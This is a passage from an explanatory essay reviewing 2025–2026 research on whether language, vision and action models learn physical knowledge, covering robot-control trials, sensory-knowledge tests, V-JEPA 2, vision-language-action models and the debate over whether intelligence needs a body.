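Astra arranged digits to make the largest number in 60 percent of attempts, while no specialized network succeeded in more than 5 percent. It built a tower in 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best specialized network, and once knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra could pick out the matching tile but never completed the move. The best specialized network completed it in 90 percent of attempts.

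This looks like what we would expect if text teaches a model what to do but not how to do it. Studies of other robots report similar results. In a pilot study with two arms, *VICTR* (2026) reports that Astra always identified the right objects and the directions in which the arms would move, though it had never trained on that robot. The main difficulty was still carrying out the movements. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball, a task two teams of people had tried the year before. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes to finish the four preparatory tasks that all the teams had completed, such as connecting to the dog's camera. The faster team of people had taken three hours. But Opus 4.7's program knocked the ball about without controlling it. The teams' programs had also failed to control the ball, although people could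 nudge it home gently when they steered the dog by hand.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their results can't separate the effects of missing physical knowledge from those of poor vision or the limits of the software that connects the model to the robot. The choice of commands matters, for instance. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra did worse when it had to specify the angle of each joint than when it specified where the hand should go. Text may contribute to this difference, since people write "move your hand to the left" but almost never write how far to bend the elbow. But a simple geometrical program can convert hand positions into joint angles, so the model can control an arm without that knowledge.

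The same researchers raised Astra's success rate on RoboDojo to 81.9 percent through preparation and extra steps. Before the test, Astra studied recorded demonstrations of each task and wrote notes and programs for later use. The researchers also allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps, which roughly tripled its success rate and helped most on precision tasks. When a grasp failed, Astra could often detect the failure and try a different grasp.

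Much of the imprecision was therefore in the models' first attempts. Similarly, in Anthropic's toy problems with a pendulum and pinball flippers, most newer models did no better than older ones on their first attempts, but improved more when they could try again. The models had a rough idea of what to do from general knowledge, and used feedback from the particular machine to find the right numbers.

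Repeated attempts are less useful on real robots, which can break things or wear out. Zhang and colleagues' hardware tests damaged equipment. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes trials on eight real robot set-ups, in which Astra was good at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. In the simulation that kept running while Astra reasoned, it also lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

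The most recent results show fast but uneven progress. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, the same kind of humanoid that every model had failed with in Anthropic's test. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep its notes and programs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial, and GPT-6.2 Astra played melodies on a toy piano and did sums on an abacus perfectly. None of the tasks required the robot to get up from the floor, so the scores don't show whether the models can now do that.

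In the models' 90 combined attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Doing a sum on an abacus takes some reasoning, but the beads move in the same simple way every time. A damp shirt changes shape whenever the hand moves, and few people have described in writing how it changes.

But even precise movement is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot controllers by their odds of beating an older specialized network. On precision tasks, the top controller's odds did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months. By November, language models ranked first and second overall, although they were still slow and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

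Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this improvement came from text. Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's progress with the robot dog to general scaling, not to a concerted effort to improve its robotics. Williams connects Astra's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had demonstrated by having Astra build 3D models of houses and a car transmission on a computer. If Astra learned some of that skill by building such models and checking how they looked, that part came from practice with images and software, though not with a robot.

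## Do images, video and practice supply what text leaves out?

A photograph of a full mug shows how wide the mug is and how close the coffee is to the rim. A video also shows how the coffee moves when someone lifts the mug too quickly. Neither shows how hard the fingers are pressing, but a robot with force sensors can measure that and find out what happens when it presses less. So images should mainly add knowledge of appearance and layout, video motion and timing, and action with feedback force, contact and the results of one's own actions. Networks may not learn these things from such data, though. The taxi and planet experiments showed that a network can predict its data very well without learning what produced them.

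### What images add

A vision-language model is usually a language model with extra parts. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and another component converts these into a form the language model can process like tokens. Developers train the combination on pictures paired with text. Many of these models start from a text-only model that is also public, so researchers can compare the two.

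In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with text-only models on more than 1,700 test items about the senses. The items contain no pictures, so any advantage of the vision-language models must come from what they learned in training.

The first of the two tests has 349 sets of three adjectives, such as "dry", "waterless" and "wet". A model gets this set right if its internal representation of "dry" is closer to "waterless" than to "wet". Chance alone would give a score of 50 percent. The best score, 72 percent, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, did better than BERT on visual words (75 percent against 70) but worse on words for the other senses.

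The second test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions. One is whether people's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back, and another is which of four fruits has the roughest skin. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 percent right, and people got 86 percent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four text-only models and for vision-language models built on them.

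| Starting model | Visual questions, text only | Visual questions, with images | Other senses, text only | Other senses, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32.6 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.4 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.9 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 52.8 | 54.5 | 86.3 | 87.5 |

The vision-language models did only 2.3 points better on average. Images may account for only part of this difference, because at least one of these models also had extra training in following instructions.

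Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92 percent on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, slightly above the human score of 88. A model can learn that coffee is bitter without tasting it, because writers often mention it. Claude scored only 60 percent on the visual questions, most of which require reasoning about space. One question is which way the opening faces in the bottom half of a 3 cut horizontally. The answer is left, but Claude chose up. The low visual scores therefore reflect spatial reasoning more than knowledge of how things look. Yang and colleagues suggest that still pictures with captions teach a model mostly surface features. The models they tested date from about 2024, and newer ones seem to be much better at spatial reasoning.

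A model can also receive a picture and make little use of it. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models images and text that disagreed. The models shifted toward the more reliable source, but only 11 to 82 percent as far as an ideal observer would have, and many of their answers copied the text.

### A person made of dots

People can recognize a human figure from only a few dots placed at its main joints. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues showed such a figure to several models, and one described it as a constellation (*Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, 2025; published in *Neuron*, April 2026). Gemini 2.0 failed even when the researchers exaggerated the position of the limbs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but according to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’*, even the best models failed when the researchers rotated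 the picture by 20 degrees.

That figure was a still image, although news reports described moving dots. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested motion with 158 recordings of one person doing an action, such as sweeping a floor, and 70 of two people interacting. Six models had to choose the right description from three. They averaged 38 percent correct for single figures, when guessing would give 33 percent. Two people who took the test averaged 93 percent.

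The models received only eight consecutive frames of each recording. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, less than one walking step takes. Gemini received all eight frames combined in a single picture. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may explain part of the failure.

Models in 2025 also had difficulty generating such figures. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that more than 90 percent of the models they evaluated could not produce a basic human figure in dots, let alone make it move naturally.

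The UCLA account attributes people's skill at this test to a lifetime of experience with their own bodies. But it also mentions that newborns, who have never walked, can recognize the figures. Evolution may have supplied much of the skill, in which case a model might learn it from enough video without a body.

### Predicting video without predicting pixels

In his 2022 case against language models, Yann LeCun argued that a model trained to predict tokens does not learn to predict the state of the world after an action, which a system has to do to plan. Predicting every pixel of the next video frame would not be a good substitute. Nobody can predict where each leaf of a tree will be as it moves in the wind, so a network trained on pixels uses much of its capacity on details that are unpredictable and rarely matter.

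LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a scene into an abstract description, a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the description of a part of the scene it has not received. The encoder can leave out details such as leaves and keep the path of a thrown ball. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that also left out detail, DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules, by predicting only the quantities it needed for planning.

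V-JEPA 2, a Meta system that LeCun helped develop, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of each clip and trained the system to minimize

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, which the researchers counted only for the hidden parts. There is an easy way to cheat, because an encoder that gave every video the same description would make prediction trivial. To prevent this, the target comes from E′, a copy of the encoder that changes slowly and that training cannot adjust directly to make the task easier.

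Video seems to teach a network something that images don't. The video encoder V-JEPA 2 was right 75 percent of the time on clips where recognizing the action requires several frames, compared with 55 percent for the best of three image encoders. It was slightly worse than the image encoders at naming what was in a photograph, with 85 percent against 88. The encoders were trained on different datasets, so the choice of video or images may not account for the whole difference.

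Ordinary video doesn't record which command would produce a movement. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the gripper's position in each frame. The predictor received an action, defined as a change in position, and learned to predict the next frame's description. To plan, the system compares possible actions with a picture of the goal and chooses

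a* = the a that minimizes ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the position of the gripper, z describes the present image and z_goal describes the picture of the goal. The robot makes the first move, takes a new image and plans again.

The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a VLA trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot episodes and then trained further on the same collection of arm recordings. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

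| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Oddly, V-JEPA 2 moved the box to a new place more often than it grasped the box in the separate grasping test. Chance may explain some of this, since there were so few attempts. The researchers also made planning easier in the pick-and-place tasks by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages.

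Predicting abstract descriptions was also much faster than predicting images. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos, a video generator that Assran and colleagues adapted for the same arm, took four minutes and never completed a pick-and-place task. But 16 seconds is far too slow to catch a slipping mug. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, and prediction errors built up over longer plans.

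A larger system from Meta suggests that more data and computing power help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) used training data from 12 kinds of robot, including 15,022 hours of video, with actions recorded for 6,692 hours of robot operation. As they used more computing power, prediction error fell smoothly and robots succeeded more often. Only predictors with at least 2 billion weights learned to keep the gripper closed after grasping an object. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

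Systems of this type may still fail to learn about velocity from video. A photograph of a ball in the air looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling, and *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that no encoder can recover velocity from a single frame. If a JEPA is trained to predict the description of one frame, its target therefore contains no velocity. This result seems to apply to V-JEPA 2's robot version, which encodes each frame separately. However, its predictor also receives earlier frames and could estimate speed from the change between them.

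### Are language models and JEPA on one continuum?

Dubois argues that LeCun presents a difference of degree as a choice between opposites. Developers can move in steps from training a model to predict the next token to training it to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state. At that last step, the model predicts an abstract state instead of a word, but it can still learn from ordinary text. A JEPA that predicts the effect of actions is the next step. Dubois also argues that a language model can plan further ahead when it writes out its reasoning, without any change to its design.

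This is a good answer to the claim that token prediction and state prediction are completely different methods, but it does less to address the problem of missing knowledge. Changing what a model predicts may help it use its training text better, but it can't recover a grip force that nobody wrote down. Dubois acknowledges that the last step requires a different kind of data: an observation, an action and the observation that follows. He agrees with LeCun that such systems are the eventual goal and disagrees mainly about how to reach it.

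### How a VLA learns to move

A VLA learns actions more directly. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the method to RT-2. Its developers started with a vision-language model, wrote robot movements as tokens, and continued training on a mixture of robot recordings and web data, so the network predicted movements the same way it predicted words. Most newer VLAs produce continuous numbers instead and predict a short series of movements at a time, so that the robot can move smoothly while the network computes the next series.

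*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA trained on an unusually large amount of data. The VLA starts from Qwen3-VL, a public vision-language model, and adds a smaller network that produces movements. For pretraining, Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings without robots, by having people use hand-held grippers with cameras. Software cut the recordings into segments of equal length, and another AI model described how the scene changed in each one. The VLA then learned to produce the movement that led from the first image in each segment to the described result. One training example in ten was ordinary image and text data, to preserve what the model had already learned.

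The network that produces movements starts from random numbers and improves them in steps. In training, the developers mix a recorded movement a with random noise ε:

ã = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

with t between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the scene and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, a − ε. In use, it starts from noise and repeats

ã ← ã + 0.2 × predicted direction

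five times. Suppose the right movement is 10 millimeters and the random starting value is −2. A perfect network predicts a direction of 12, so each step adds 2.4, and the values are 0.4, 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 and 10.

Post-training used about 10,000 more hours, most of them from Xiaomi's own robots, and replaced the descriptions of scenes with the kind of instructions people give. After training on an average of less than ten more hours of examples per task, the model succeeded 75 percent of the time on four difficult tasks, compared with 40 percent for an earlier VLA called π0.5.

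In Xiaomi's experiments, adding data improved predictions more than enlarging the model did. This fits the view that Moravec's paradox is now largely due to a shortage of recorded actions, though better predictions of recorded movements may not improve a robot's performance by as much.

Kadam and Parsa also report that π0.5's developers removed different parts of its training data to see what each contributed. Recordings from other robots and places were important for working in unfamiliar homes. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot recordings, and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. So pictures and text seem to have helped the robot recognize objects more than they helped it move.

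A network that learns from demonstrations copies movements that someone else chose, so it isn't practicing. Kadam and Parsa describe a method, RECAP, that also uses the robot's own attempts. A second network estimates how well an attempt should go, and the VLA learns which actions turned out better or worse than expected. Developers used RECAP for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

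The vision-language-action models (VLAs) in Kadam and Parsa's survey usually take as input camera images, an instruction and the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint positions. A VLA with only these inputs has to judge contact largely by sight, so the action data developers now collect may still leave out much of what fingers feel.

VLAs also learn shortcuts. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene. Xie and Alanwar tested a VLA in scenes whose layout had always matched the task during training. When they changed the instruction, the model carried out the new task in none of the trials, because it could predict the movements it had learned from the layout and ignored the words. The same kind of network succeeded 97 percent of the time in a scene where only the instruction identified the task.

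### Does intelligence need a body?

In *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Akila Kadambi, the lead researcher on the dot tests, argues that AI doesn't truly understand the world because it doesn't experience it. She and her colleagues distinguish two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment is interacting with the world through sensing and movement, which robots already do to some degree. Internal embodiment is continuously monitoring one's own condition, such as hunger, temperature or tiredness, and keeping it within safe limits. No current language model has internal embodiment in the biological sense.

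The researchers think internal embodiment would make AI safer. They argue that a tired or uncertain person has a reason to slow down, while a language model faces no consequences for a confident mistake. As evidence, they cite experiments in which simulated agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked. These experiments fall far short of showing that similar signals would make a language model more careful.

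Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take the opposite view. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, because language models already predict text extremely well. In their view, the other three require contact with something outside the symbols, so that the system can tell good results from bad and find out what its actions cause, but a digital environment with consistent rules could provide this. They imagine an agent that earns money on the internet by fixing code and selling software, while a person passes identity checks and transfers money for it.

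One can object that the person in this example does some of the physical work, as Andon Labs' staff did when Claudius ran its shop. Ma and Narayanan would reply that the agent has all the ideas and the person only follows instructions. They also concede that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that it is necessary for intelligence. Someone who considers handling a wet glass a form of intelligence will not accept their definition, and no experiment can settle which definition to use.

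The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kadambi and colleagues propose giving systems lasting internal signals, for example of uncertainty and processing load, that would influence what the systems do. They don't ask developers to copy human biology, and a program with no body could have such signals. Ma and Narayanan's argument gives no reason to object to them.

Researchers can test whether the signals would help. Geiping's experiments come closest so far, and they did not reliably improve models' confidence estimates. But his models only learned to report on their internal activity, whereas Kadambi proposes that a system should also act on such information, for example by declining to answer when its uncertainty is high.
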